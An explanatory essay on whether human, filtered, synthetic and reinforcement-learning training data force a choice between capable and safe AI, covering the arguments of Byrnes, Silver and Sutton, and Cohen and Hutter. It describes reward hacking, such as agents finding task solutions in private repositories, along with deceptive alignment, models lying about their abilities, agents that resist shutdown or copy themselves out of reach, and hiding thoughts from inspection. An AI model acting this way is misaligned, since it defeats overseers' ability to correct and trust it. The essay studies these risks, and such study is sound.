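# Do the ways of making training data force a choice between capable and safe AI?

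## What are the ways of making training data, and what would count as a trade-off?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a very large body of examples. What a model can do, and much of how it behaves, therefore depends on its training data. Developers can collect what people have written, remove parts of it, have another model write more, or let the model practise on tasks and reward its successes. Some researchers argue that these methods can produce only a system that stays near the limits of human data or one that goes past them and becomes dangerous. To judge that argument, we need to know what each kind of data supplies and what it would mean for ability and safety to conflict.

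### How developers train a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes development as a sequence of stages. Developers first gather and clean the data, then pretrain the model to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In the textbook notation used in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), training maximises the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁), where uᵢ is the token at position i and the tokens after the bar are the k tokens before it. No one has to label the data, because the text itself shows which token comes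 next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening line of a function, it writes code that looks like what people write. Because pretraining favours likely continuations rather than correct ones, the model may well add another mistake to a file full of them.

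Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on demonstrations, such as a programming question paired with a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely and the penalised ones less so. The reward may come from people who compare answers and mark the better one, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program compiles or passes its tests. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a checked result, whatever steps the model took to reach it. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used.

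### Where the data comes from

Most leading developers don't publish how they make their training data. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. It released six models with their training data and the code that produced the data, and documented the whole process in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The paper shows what each source of data can contribute to a model that writes programs.

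Human data is text, code and other records that people made. It includes published code, manuals, questions on programming forums and arguments about why something broke. One code collection the K2 Team used holds 57 million Python files. A model can use these sources to learn the grammar of a programming language, the usual way to sort a list, and what an error message tends to mean. Human data is also used in post-training, as demonstrations and as judgements about which of two answers is better, both of which are expensive. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts a human preference judgement at a dollar or more as of 2026, against less than a cent for one from an AI model. He thinks people remain essential where models are at the edge of their ability and where someone has to establish the correct answer.

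Data filtering removes chosen material before training. Developers mostly use it to improve quality. The K2 Team ran automatic classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents, about 6.75 trillion tokens, and sorted them into five tiers, the top one holding just under a trillion tokens. The team also removed duplicates and personal information. For a programming model, this kind of filtering keeps clear tutorials and drops garbled text. Filtering can also serve safety. A developer could remove the source code of computer viruses, and Bengio and colleagues list removing dangerous knowledge among the uses of data curation. Van Duijn and colleagues note that automatic filters can mistakenly suppress legitimate text in dialects such as African American English. Experiments are needed to measure how much ability a model loses when developers filter for safety.

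Synthetic data is training data that an AI model wrote in whole or in part. The K2 Team had no large stock of programming exercises, so it made one. A model asked repeatedly for a programming problem produces problems that are much alike, so the team built each request from a programming concept, a snippet of 20 to 30 lines of real code, and a random draw of settings such as difficulty and field of application. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, turned these requests into 259 million tasks and then wrote solutions with its reasoning spelled out. The requests thus drew on human data, while the model supplied worked reasoning, which people seldom write down. The tasks also picked up the model's habits, and the team had to remove a phrase wishing the solver good luck from the end of 73% of them.

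The K2 Team did not run most of this synthetic code to check that it worked, reasoning that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps and that discarding it would waste more than it saved. That is sensible for pretraining, where the aim is breadth, but it means that synthetic text alone gives no assurance that a program is correct. Synthetic text also does not easily make a model better than the one that generated it. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's outputs, cannot directly advance the state of the art because the stronger model must already exist.

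Self-generated data is data a model makes for its own further training, including tasks it invents and its attempts to solve them. The correctness of those attempts can directly affect training. In one part of its post-training, the K2 Team gave its largest model hard problems, mainly in mathematics, science and coding, after dropping those the model already solved at least seven times in eight. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and for coding tasks rule-based checks set the reward. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program scores about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the passing programs more likely and those of the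 failing programs less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward is the same, and the team discards the group. The method makes occasional successes more frequent, and it needs a check that can recognise them. The successful program can be one that nobody has written before, which is why self-generated data is central to the question of whether models can surpass people. The check also provides correction from outside the model, without which repeated training of this kind would be a closed loop.

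Synthetic data and reinforcement learning are now ordinary parts of advanced training. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion pretraining tokens used for four of the *K2-Horizon* models are synthetic. The Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) was pretrained on roughly 8.2 trillion tokens, also including synthetic data. Anthropic keeps its recipe private, but its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text and images, some from Anthropic models that are not on the market, along with prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. It gives no proportions. AIAL, a research group that grades such summaries, faulted this one in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) for describing the data only in general terms and not listing the models that made the synthetic part.

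Most of the evidence on how private laboratories use reinforcement learning comes from industry sources. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter, that major capability gains were coming from more computing power for reinforcement learning. In February, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, a data supplier to Google DeepMind and Meta, was working mostly on reinforcement learning. Scale AI has a commercial interest in this account because it sells that service, but the account is consistent with the published recipes.

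### Misuse safety and alignment

"Safe" covers two properties that a choice of training data can affect differently. Misuse safety is how little help a model gives to people who want to do harm. Alignment is how closely a model's own aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues similarly put cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions.

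Anthropic (2026) assesses a model's dangerous capabilities and its unintended behaviour separately before release. It treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it runs automatic filters to block requests for such help. It estimates that the same model poses a low risk of catastrophic harm from behaviour Anthropic did not intend. A model can therefore have dangerous knowledge and still behave largely as its makers intend.

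If developers remove every description of how to break into computers from the programming model's training data, the model becomes less useful to a criminal, but its alignment need not change. It might still tell its user that a program works when it has never run it. Reinforcement learning with a careless check can create an alignment problem, even in a model that knows nothing about weapons. During training for *K2-Horizon*, an oversight briefly gave the model's agents access to the team's private repositories, where they could find solutions to their tasks. A model that earns its reward by copying the answer is reward hacking, meaning it scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task.

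A method can improve misuse safety and damage alignment at the same time. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its reply to a harmful request contains no useful help. The model gets the reward if it openly declines, but also if it falsely claims not to know the answer. Enough of this training could produce a model that is hard to misuse but has learned to lie about what it can do. The reverse can also happen, since a model that faithfully does whatever its user wants will also help a user who wants to make a virus.

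### Two ways for a system to be limited

"Limited" also has two meanings, which arguments about data often confuse. A system may be limited because it learned only from people, through imitative learning, which trains it to output what a person would have written or done in the same situation. If the method works as described, the system performs about as well as the people it copied. A system may also be limited because its developers deliberately withheld particular knowledge. That gap is narrow, and the method doesn't limit the system's other abilities.

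A model can be limited in how skilled it is or in which subjects it knows, and the two limits carry very different risks. A model that learned programming purely by imitation might write ordinary software as well as a good engineer and viruses as well as a competent criminal. Another model might have seen no material on viruses and yet, after long practice against automatic tests, write sorting programs that run faster than any engineer's. The claim that systems must be either limited or dangerous concerns the first limit, the ceiling that imitation puts on skill. An experiment in which a model keeps its general ability after its developers filter out weapons research therefore has little bearing on that claim. The two limits are still related, because a sufficiently able system might work out for itself what the filter removed.

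### What would make a trade-off forced

A recipe is the whole choice of data and training methods. In an invented example, developers have tried two recipes. Recipe A produces a model that scores 80 on a test of ability and 70 on a test of safety. Recipe B filters the data and adds refusal training, and its model scores 70 on ability and 85 on safety. A developer who moves from A to B gains 15 points of safety and loses 10 points of ability. That 10-point loss is the safety tax, the ability a model loses because of a safety measure. Such losses occur in practice. Van Duijn and colleagues call them an alignment tax and write that optimising a model to be safe and helpful usually degrades other capabilities, such as factual recall or creativity.

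The claim that a trade-off is forced is much stronger. It means that no recipe C, tried or untried, could score 80 on ability and 85 on safety. The results for A and B cannot establish this, because they cover only two of a vast number of possible recipes. B may also have lost its 10 points for reasons that have little to do with safety. Perhaps its filter threw out harmless programming tutorials along with the viruses, and a more careful filter would have kept them.

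The ranking of recipes can also change with the size of the model. When the K2 Team compared three mixtures of pretraining data, the one that did best in small models, with 1.5 billion weights, was predicted to do worst at 32 billion. The comparison covered only ability, and the predicted gap between the best and worst mixtures was only about two points. Still, it is a reason not to draw a general rule from a pair of small experiments.

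It would be just as wrong to assume that C can be built. If nobody has built it or shown that it is impossible, the question is open. Two teams failing to build C would be very weak evidence against it, but if fifty teams using quite different methods all stopped at about the same line, C would look unlikely. Ruling it out would still take an argument that covers every recipe, for instance that whatever raises ability to 80 also produces the behaviour that keeps safety below 85.

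A single working C, by contrast, would refute the claim, but only at those scores. It would leave open whether a model could reach 95 on ability and keep its 85 on safety, and the argument about systems that go beyond human data concerns such high levels of ability. The parts of the safety score would also matter. If C reached 85 by refusing more criminals while deceiving its own users more often, it would have improved misuse safety but worsened alignment, so the conflict would remain despite the higher average.

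## Why might the choice be between a limited system and a dangerous one?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes an argument about training in general, not just particular models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies. He expects this "by default", meaning unless someone invents a new technique to prevent it.

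His argument comes down to five premises:

1. An AI that founds and runs companies for years, or invents new sciences, is not acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the system imitates people, or it searches for actions that achieve a goal.
3. Imitation cannot take a system far past human data.
4. A search for actions that achieve a goal is ruthless by default.
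5. Demand for systems that go far past human data will keep developers working until they have one.

If all five are true, a system either stays near the limits of human data or becomes dangerous when it goes past them, and developers will not be content with the first. This is the dichotomy argument. The only way out is to invent a technique that makes goal-directed search less ruthless, which Byrnes is working on.

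### What supports the premises

It is hard to dispute that impressive action needs an explanation. A program that typed random characters would almost never produce a sound business plan, let alone carry one out. If an AI can do both, something in the recipe its developers used must make good actions more likely than bad ones. This is true of any recipe, so the argument also applies to those nobody has tried.

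The claim that there are only two explanations is less secure. Byrnes calls the goal-directed one consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their expected results, not the ethical theory. Reinforcement learning chooses actions this way by trial and error, and planning algorithms do so by predicting the result of each possible action. When commenters asked how he knew there was no third explanation, Byrnes replied that hand-written programs can also do impressive things, though he doubts they could reach superintelligence. He thought that if another approach plausibly could, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. His reply shows that an expert knows of no third explanation, which is weaker support for the claim than an argument that none exists.

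One commenter pointed out that people also learn from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes answered that surprise changes what a person believes, while imitation and goal pursuit explain how a system chooses what to do. Current language models combine the two, imitating during pretraining and then practising for rewards. The argument therefore holds only if any ability far beyond human data comes from the goal-directed part and brings ruthlessness with it.

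Byrnes argues that imitation has limits by pointing to human history. People have had much the same brains since the Pleistocene, yet they invented language, science and the modern economy with no outside source of training data. He doubts that language models could do anything similar, even if millions of them spent thousands of years in a sealed simulated world. A field that doesn't exist yet offers no human examples to copy, so the models would have to decide which of their new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would pile up with no outside check. If they kept whatever worked, they would be learning through selection by results, not by imitation. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, adds that if someone did get a language model to keep learning in this way, the learning would come from the program that assembled new data and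 retrained the model, not from imitation.

These judgements are about the models of early 2026. In an interview for the podcast *Doom Debates* (2026), Byrnes granted that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would have underestimated what language models could do. He still thought that they struggled more the less a task resembled anything on the internet or in the data that AI companies commission.

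Byrnes bases the claim that goal-directed search is ruthless on how the algorithms work and on what they have done in practice. Their designers built them to find whatever actions maximise an objective, so harming someone counts against a plan only if it lowers the plan's score on that objective. "It's good if the human is happy" then becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely so that it would never lose. In a boat-racing game, another program's boat earned points by spinning in circles while on fire.

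Those programs exploited flaws in small games, which does not make them callous. Byrnes's argument that such a system would kill people depends on the same search operating with a broad understanding of the world. People are a partial counterexample, since they plan and learn from reward, yet most of them care about others for their own sake. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the human brain's reward system. He takes it as strong evidence that capable systems need not be ruthless, though he notes that a kind mind might need a human body and childhood.

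The forecast about demand is based on how much money such AI could make. Byrnes describes a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can do what humanity has done over its history, though the phrase is better read as hyperbole than as an estimate. Investors are interested. *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website, reports a first funding round of around a billion dollars for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that David Silver, the researcher behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded to pursue AI that learns from its own experience. But demand only determines what developers will attempt. If a recipe could produce AI that is both highly capable and safe, the same customers would pay for it, and probably prefer it. The prediction of danger therefore depends on the technical premises.

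### The kind of system Byrnes expects

Byrnes sees two possible futures for language models. In one, they always get their abilities mainly from imitation and never reach superintelligence, and someone reaches it with a different kind of AI. In the other, someone finds a way to take language models far past human data, which he thinks would require the full power of goal-directed search. He expects the resulting AI to be ruthless by default in both cases.

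Byrnes considers the new kind of AI more likely, and most of his research is about it. He calls it "brain-like" AI and classes it as model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the results of its actions. One part, the actor, proposes actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward they will bring. He thinks that, for safety purposes, this agent would have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games and Atari games, than with ChatGPT.

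This expectation affects what can count as evidence. The good conduct of today's chatbots does little to refute Byrnes, since he agrees that they mostly behave well and attributes it to imitation. He also concedes to his imaginary optimist that he has no direct evidence about machines that don't exist. In the comments he did list some results that would confuse him, though he stopped short of saying that they would change his mind:

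- A company skips pretraining, trains a model by reinforcement learning alone, and the model turns out not to be ruthless. This would definitely confuse him.
- A company uses so much reinforcement learning that the model's written reasoning no longer resembles any language, and the model is still not ruthless. This would probably confuse him.
- Reinforcement learning produces answers that the pretrained model had almost no chance of giving, around 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, however cleverly anyone sampled from it. This might confuse him.

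### Why pretraining makes models decent, and what reinforcement learning costs

Byrnes attributes the good conduct of language models to how pretraining works. Training on text where the next letter is "a" makes the model more likely to output "a" there. He calls this direct conversion of observations into behaviour a "magical transmutation" because it doesn't happen in people. A person who hears a sentence has learned a sound, but saying it takes commands to the throat and mouth. People copy others selectively, because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does.

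Byrnes gives the example of an observer with no social instincts who watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds people standing in it. That is useful if the observer wants ice cream, but it gives no reason to queue politely when pushing in would work better. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would learn about people in this way, as facts to use. A pretrained language model instead takes on the behaviour itself. In human writing, someone who acts kindly is usually not hiding a plot, so a model that continues such writing will usually be kind without a plot too.

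Post-training then selects among the patterns of behaviour that pretraining left. Byrnes sketches three kinds: behaviour that is nice and stays nice, behaviour that is nice only until there is a chance to betray people, and behaviour that is incoherent or bad-tempered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these make up 60, 2 and 38 of every 100 responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removes the 38 because raters dislike them. It can't separate the 2 from the 60 because they look alike to raters, so one in 31 of the remaining responses is treacherous.

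Outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the proportions of honest and treacherous behaviour. Suppose the honest patterns succeed on 10% of hard tasks and the treacherous ones, which are free to cheat, succeed on 30%. Rewarding success then keeps, on average, 6 of 60 honest responses and 0.6 of 2 treacherous ones. The model gets better at hard tasks, but one response in 11 is now treacherous. Byrnes calls this an exchange rate, in which developers gain competence but get a worse ratio of treacherous to trustworthy behaviour. He drew the ratio as worsening partly on theoretical grounds and partly because heavy users reported that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more.

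Byrnes is confident that developers can lower the rate, because early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and developers can fix those. After a commenter pointed out that Anthropic had made Claude 4 cheat on its rewards much less than Claude 3.7, he agreed that there was room for improvement. He writes that he does not know whether the rate can reach zero. A system could pursue almost any goal better if it secretly copied itself across the internet and gathered money and power, he argues, so rewarding success will favour such plans wherever they are possible.

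The trade-off would be forced only if no method could bring the rate to zero, and Byrnes doesn't claim that for language models. The ratio in the invented example also depends heavily on the tasks, because if cheating never helped, both kinds of pattern would succeed equally often and the ratio would stay at one in 31.

### How much of a skill comes from pretraining?

Byrnes estimates that 99% of a current model's skilled behaviour comes from imitation and 1% from post-training. He supports this with what he calls a somewhat made-up example of a model writing a difficult mathematical proof. With random weights, the model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of succeeding. The probability rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning with checked answers.

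We can compare these steps in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability. The gain from a step is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probability after it to the probability before it. For pretraining, that is log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰), or 47 × log₂10, which is about 156 bits.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits gained | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 | 95% |
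| Feedback from people or AI | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| Checked answers | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

In this example, pretraining therefore accounts for 95% of the gain, not 99%. For it to reach 99% with the same later gains, the starting probability would have to be about 10⁻²⁴⁸. A starting probability that low may be more realistic, because an untrained model spreads its guesses roughly evenly over its vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, any particular string of ten tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰. Proofs are much longer than that, although a theorem usually has many acceptable proofs.

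But if a longer answer can raise the share from 95% to 99%, the count is measuring something besides mathematical skill. Most of those bits reflect learning to write at all. If developers removed all mathematics from a model's pretraining data, the model would still learn to write fluent English. That would make it enormously more likely than an untrained model to produce a proof by chance, though it would be useless at mathematics. The bit count would still show a large gain from pretraining.

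The count also understates how much the last few bits matter to a user. A model that gets a proof right once in a thousand attempts is useful only to someone who can quickly check all thousand. If it succeeds three times in ten, anyone can use it. Pretraining may have made the correct proof possible, but post-training made the model produce it often enough to be useful.

In the *Doom Debates* interview, Byrnes cites research in which models trained on checked answers rarely produced anything that the pretrained model wouldn't produce within about a thousand attempts. Picking one of a thousand possibilities takes about ten bits of information, compared with the hundreds or thousands he attributes to pretraining. This is better evidence for his view than the made-up proof, though he wasn't sure how far to trust work done outside the leading companies, which may use better methods. He adds that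 reinforcement learning gives much less information per unit of computing. A model may work for five minutes and learn only that the result was good or bad, while pretraining corrects it at every token.

He allows that the rule of thumb that pretraining dominates may fail if reinforcement learning with checked answers grows enough, and writes that people should then worry more about deception. Even a few bits could affect a model's conduct, so a model could get 99% of its bits from human writing and still learn to cheat from the other 1%. In the invented example of the exchange rate, training favoured treacherous patterns over honest ones by a factor of three, which is only 1.6 bits.

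### Silver and Sutton's proposal, and Byrnes's reply

Some researchers accept that AI must go past human data and think it can do so safely. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argue for agents that learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. They say that useful human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that by definition this data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It performed at medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

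Silver and Sutton think that human judgement limits a system even when it serves only as a reward, because an expert who rates a plan before anyone has tried it will mark down good ideas that the expert doesn't understand. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens when the plan is carried out. For example, an agent would learn from whether people enjoyed a cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

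To keep such an agent working on what its user wants, they propose a reward that adapts. A neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might depend on exam results. Training has two levels. The agent learns the behaviour that earns the most reward under the network's given settings, and an outer process uses the user's reports of satisfaction to change those settings so that the user is more satisfied with the resulting behaviour. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

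Silver and Sutton expect safety benefits from agents that learn from experience. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was upsetting people and change course. People could also correct a badly chosen reward step by step, for example before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources. Learning from the physical world also takes time (a drug trial can't finish overnight), which might slow AI's improvement of itself. They admit that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, that reasoning unlike ours may be harder to interpret, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

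Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with "The Era of Experience" that learning from experience is powerful but rejects its safety plan. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise on pain of death. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because an agent can get good feedback by coercing the user.

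He thinks the adaptive reward fails because all its possible settings are bad. In his example, the reward combines 100 measurements, and the outer process sets their weights, φ. If every setting of φ would make a highly capable agent dangerous, no method of choosing φ can make it safe. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit", but acknowledges that he may have misread a vague proposal.

Developers already train an agent, watch it, and correct the reward if it misbehaves, as they could with the burning boat. Byrnes expects this to work, and to make money, until agents can plan well enough to treat being switched off or altered as an obstacle. Such an agent would behave well while people were watching and copy itself somewhere out of reach. Correction would then fail in the paperclip example, because people would never see the early signs that were supposed to prompt it.

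Byrnes makes the stronger case about Silver and Sutton's proposal. Their plan depends on a very capable agent leaving its source of feedback alone, and they give no reason to think it would. But he supports his claim that every reward in the family is dangerous only with examples. He invites readers to write down a reward function so that he can find the loophole, which doesn't prove that every one in the family has a loophole. He thinks that a reward function that would produce a capable and compassionate AI probably exists, though nobody has a plan for finding it. So he attributes the conflict between capability and safety to the methods people know, and leaves open whether another method would avoid it.

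### Could a more capable model keep human-like aims?

Commenters on the 2026 essay raised an objection that applies more to language models than to brain-like AI. A model that starts by imitating people may acquire human-like aims along with human skills. Reinforcement learning could then make it much better at pursuing goals while keeping those goals roughly like a decent person's. The commenter who made this argument most fully was presenting the optimists' case, but personally expected developers to make such models ruthless by accident unless the developers were careful or very lucky.

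Another, more hopeful commenter thought such models would more likely than not stay nice, but was less confident about superintelligence. Developers already use character training to teach a model values and a personality, and they could continue it for as long as the model learns. The commenter added that people's existing values guide how they learn, and that people notice when success at some smaller goal has taken them away from what they care about.

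Byrnes replied that this might hold for a while but not through unlimited learning. A model that invents one new field after another has to keep changing its weights, which requires some standard for which changes are good. He thinks this standard will amount to an objective to maximise, and that every round of training on it dilutes what the model got from human writing. If the human data counts as one unit and each later round adds another, the human share is 10% after nine rounds and 1% after 99.

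The same arithmetic also supports the commenter's view. If character training made up a tenth of every round, it would still be a tenth of the later training however long the process ran. Nobody in the exchange could say whether that would be enough. Byrnes's deeper worry is that training on observed behaviour rewards being good and seeming good equally, and that a capable enough model will learn to seem good. When another commenter suggested looking inside the model to tell the two apart, Byrnes answered that developers who trained against what they found there would be teaching it to hide its thoughts.

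## Is a system that only imitates people safe?

A system that only imitates people can still be unsafe, because it can go wrong in ways that the people it imitates would not. The dichotomy argument suggests otherwise: if going past human data makes a system dangerous, developers who stay within it should at least get a safe one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research plan for making AI do what its users want, similarly grants that an agent should be well behaved if it imitates well-behaved people well enough, but that condition is difficult to meet.

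### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an advanced system trained to imitate people probably won't cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitator probably imitates well, so it probably won't do this.

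Better training brings a system trained to imitate people closer to them, whereas it makes a system trained to maximise a reward better at finding plans that nobody wanted. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects an imitator to cause a catastrophe should explain carefully how that would happen. They examine six such explanations, most of which involve some part of the imitator that has its own aims and takes over the system's behaviour.

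### Could something inside the imitator take over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. For an imitator, the worry is that some part of the system chooses what to pay attention to in order to predict a person accurately, and works out that it could predict better if it controlled the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to think it could affect the world, because its choices have only ever changed one calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. The idea that they also affect things on Earth would be more complicated and explain nothing more. The reply works for a system that learns from a fixed record, but it would be weaker for one that kept learning while it acted, because its choices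 would then have visible effects outside the calculation.

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person reasoning about how to reach a goal must contain that kind of reasoning, which might lead it to conclude that controlling people helps with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner inside the system only produces a plan. If it works out how to get computers manufactured by sending emails, no computers appear until something sends the emails, and Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason why the imitator would. This reply succeeds because a system's abilities don't determine how it uses them, but it assumes that the system has copied human planning accurately.

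The strangest of the six arguments comes from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He argues that an extremely powerful predictor would compare many explanations of its data and give more weight to simple ones. Some explanations would describe whole universes whose inhabitants suspect that a predictor is simulating them. The inhabitants could broadcast data that matches the predictor's observations, so that their explanation gains weight, and then insert a deliberate error that serves their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the inhabitants would have to pick our world from some range of worlds worth influencing, so an explanation that picks our world from the same range directly, without the inhabitants, is simpler.

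Christiano disagreed in the comments on an earlier post by Cohen, *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). He argued that a civilisation could broadcast in many ways at once with little effort, while nothing about the laws of physics favours the output of one particular camera on Earth. Cohen doubted that the inhabitants could know which broadcasts would count, and the two did not agree. A later post, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, adds that no program can compute this ideal predictor exactly, so the inhabitants couldn't simulate anyone using it. The dispute is unresolved for ideal predictors, but it gives little reason to fear a real neural network. Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will build.

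In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI reads about a fictional evil AI, suspects that it is that AI, and acts accordingly. An imitator might similarly treat its own output as the start of such a story and continue it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would contain only the sort of plan that authors make up. That answers the fear of extinction, but an author can put a real threat or a known computer attack into a story, so a system connected to the internet could do lesser harm by acting out the story. Branwen's AI also isn't a pure imitator, because its makers select it for earning reward. It acts like the evil AI because it expects an enormous reward for doing so.

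### Krueger's slightly wrong planner

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) describes how a system that imitates people could become dangerous even if no part of it rebels. People plan, so a system that learns to reproduce their decisions, and that prefers simple explanations, should learn something like planning, though probably not exactly the human version. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the AI might learn the planning without the limit. Such an AI would have reasons to gather resources and resist interference, whatever its goal.

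Suppose a volunteer raises money for a school roof that costs £10,000 and stops when she has it. If x is the amount raised, she is maximising min(x, 10,000). An imitator might learn to maximise x, which is a shorter aim to describe. As long as no appeal could bring in more than £10,000, the two aims lead to the same actions. If an appeal could raise £15,000, she would still stop at £10,000, but an imitator maximising x would keep going.

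Cohen and Hutter reply that people constantly do go home. Even very thorough human work, such as making ever smaller computer chips, looks nothing like seizing the world to guarantee success, and they argue that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell the difference. They accept that a system trained on rewards might understand what people want and still do something else, because it picks its actions by reward. But an imitator's training corrects it when it departs from what a person would do. They also argue that a system that acted like a person in most situations and like an unlimited planner in a few would be more complicated to describe. They expect training to correct a wrong aim if the right one is only a small change away.

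When a commenter on Krueger's post made much the same reply, Krueger called it a very good argument but wasn't sure how much it settled. He imagined a neural network learning in jumps, first the general idea of planning and later the human restrictions on it, with a dangerous interval between the two. That interval would be fairly harmless during pretraining, because nobody carries out the model's predictions. It would matter if developers released a model that had not yet learned all the restrictions.

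Krueger also allowed that mistakes in imitation might be harmless, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a theorem to that effect for a special kind of learner. The difficulty is that one mistake can lead to completely different events. The paper's imitator deliberately underestimates how likely the person is to take each action, and it uses the leftover probability to ask for help. For example, if it is confident only that the person would choose action A at least 60% of the time and action B at least 30%, it does A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, and otherwise asks the person what to do. For any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge, the theorem puts an upper limit on how likely it can become under the imitator. The requests for help also quickly become rare.

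Pretraining includes no such step, so the theorem doesn't cover language models. For these models, Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger is strong where there are many recorded examples of where people stop. It is weaker in situations nobody has recorded, where a limited aim and an unlimited one might lead to different behavior for the first time.

### Deceptive alignment

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training could produce an AI that behaves well only because it is in training. In a model trained to imitate people, some part might have a goal of its own and work out that a bad prediction would lead training to alter it. That part would predict people accurately until developers released the model, and then pursue its goal.

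Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that such scheming might happen, and drew their examples from reinforcement learning. The scheming part would also have to represent that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training changes it, and that release will follow. A part that treated each calculation as its whole world could predict people just as well and would be simpler. This point is less secure for language models, because their training text includes many descriptions of how developers train and release language models. A model could represent those facts without applying them to its own choices, but Cohen and Hutter don't show that applying them is hard.

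They also reply that the scheming part could not protect itself. To predict well, the model must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the scheming part can only be useful by letting that answer through, and "a rock could do that." Its weights would be more useful doing something else, such as spotting exceptions, so training should gradually convert them to that use. The scheming part couldn't prevent this by choosing its outputs cleverly, because choosing whether to approve an answer gives it almost no control over changes to a huge number of weights.

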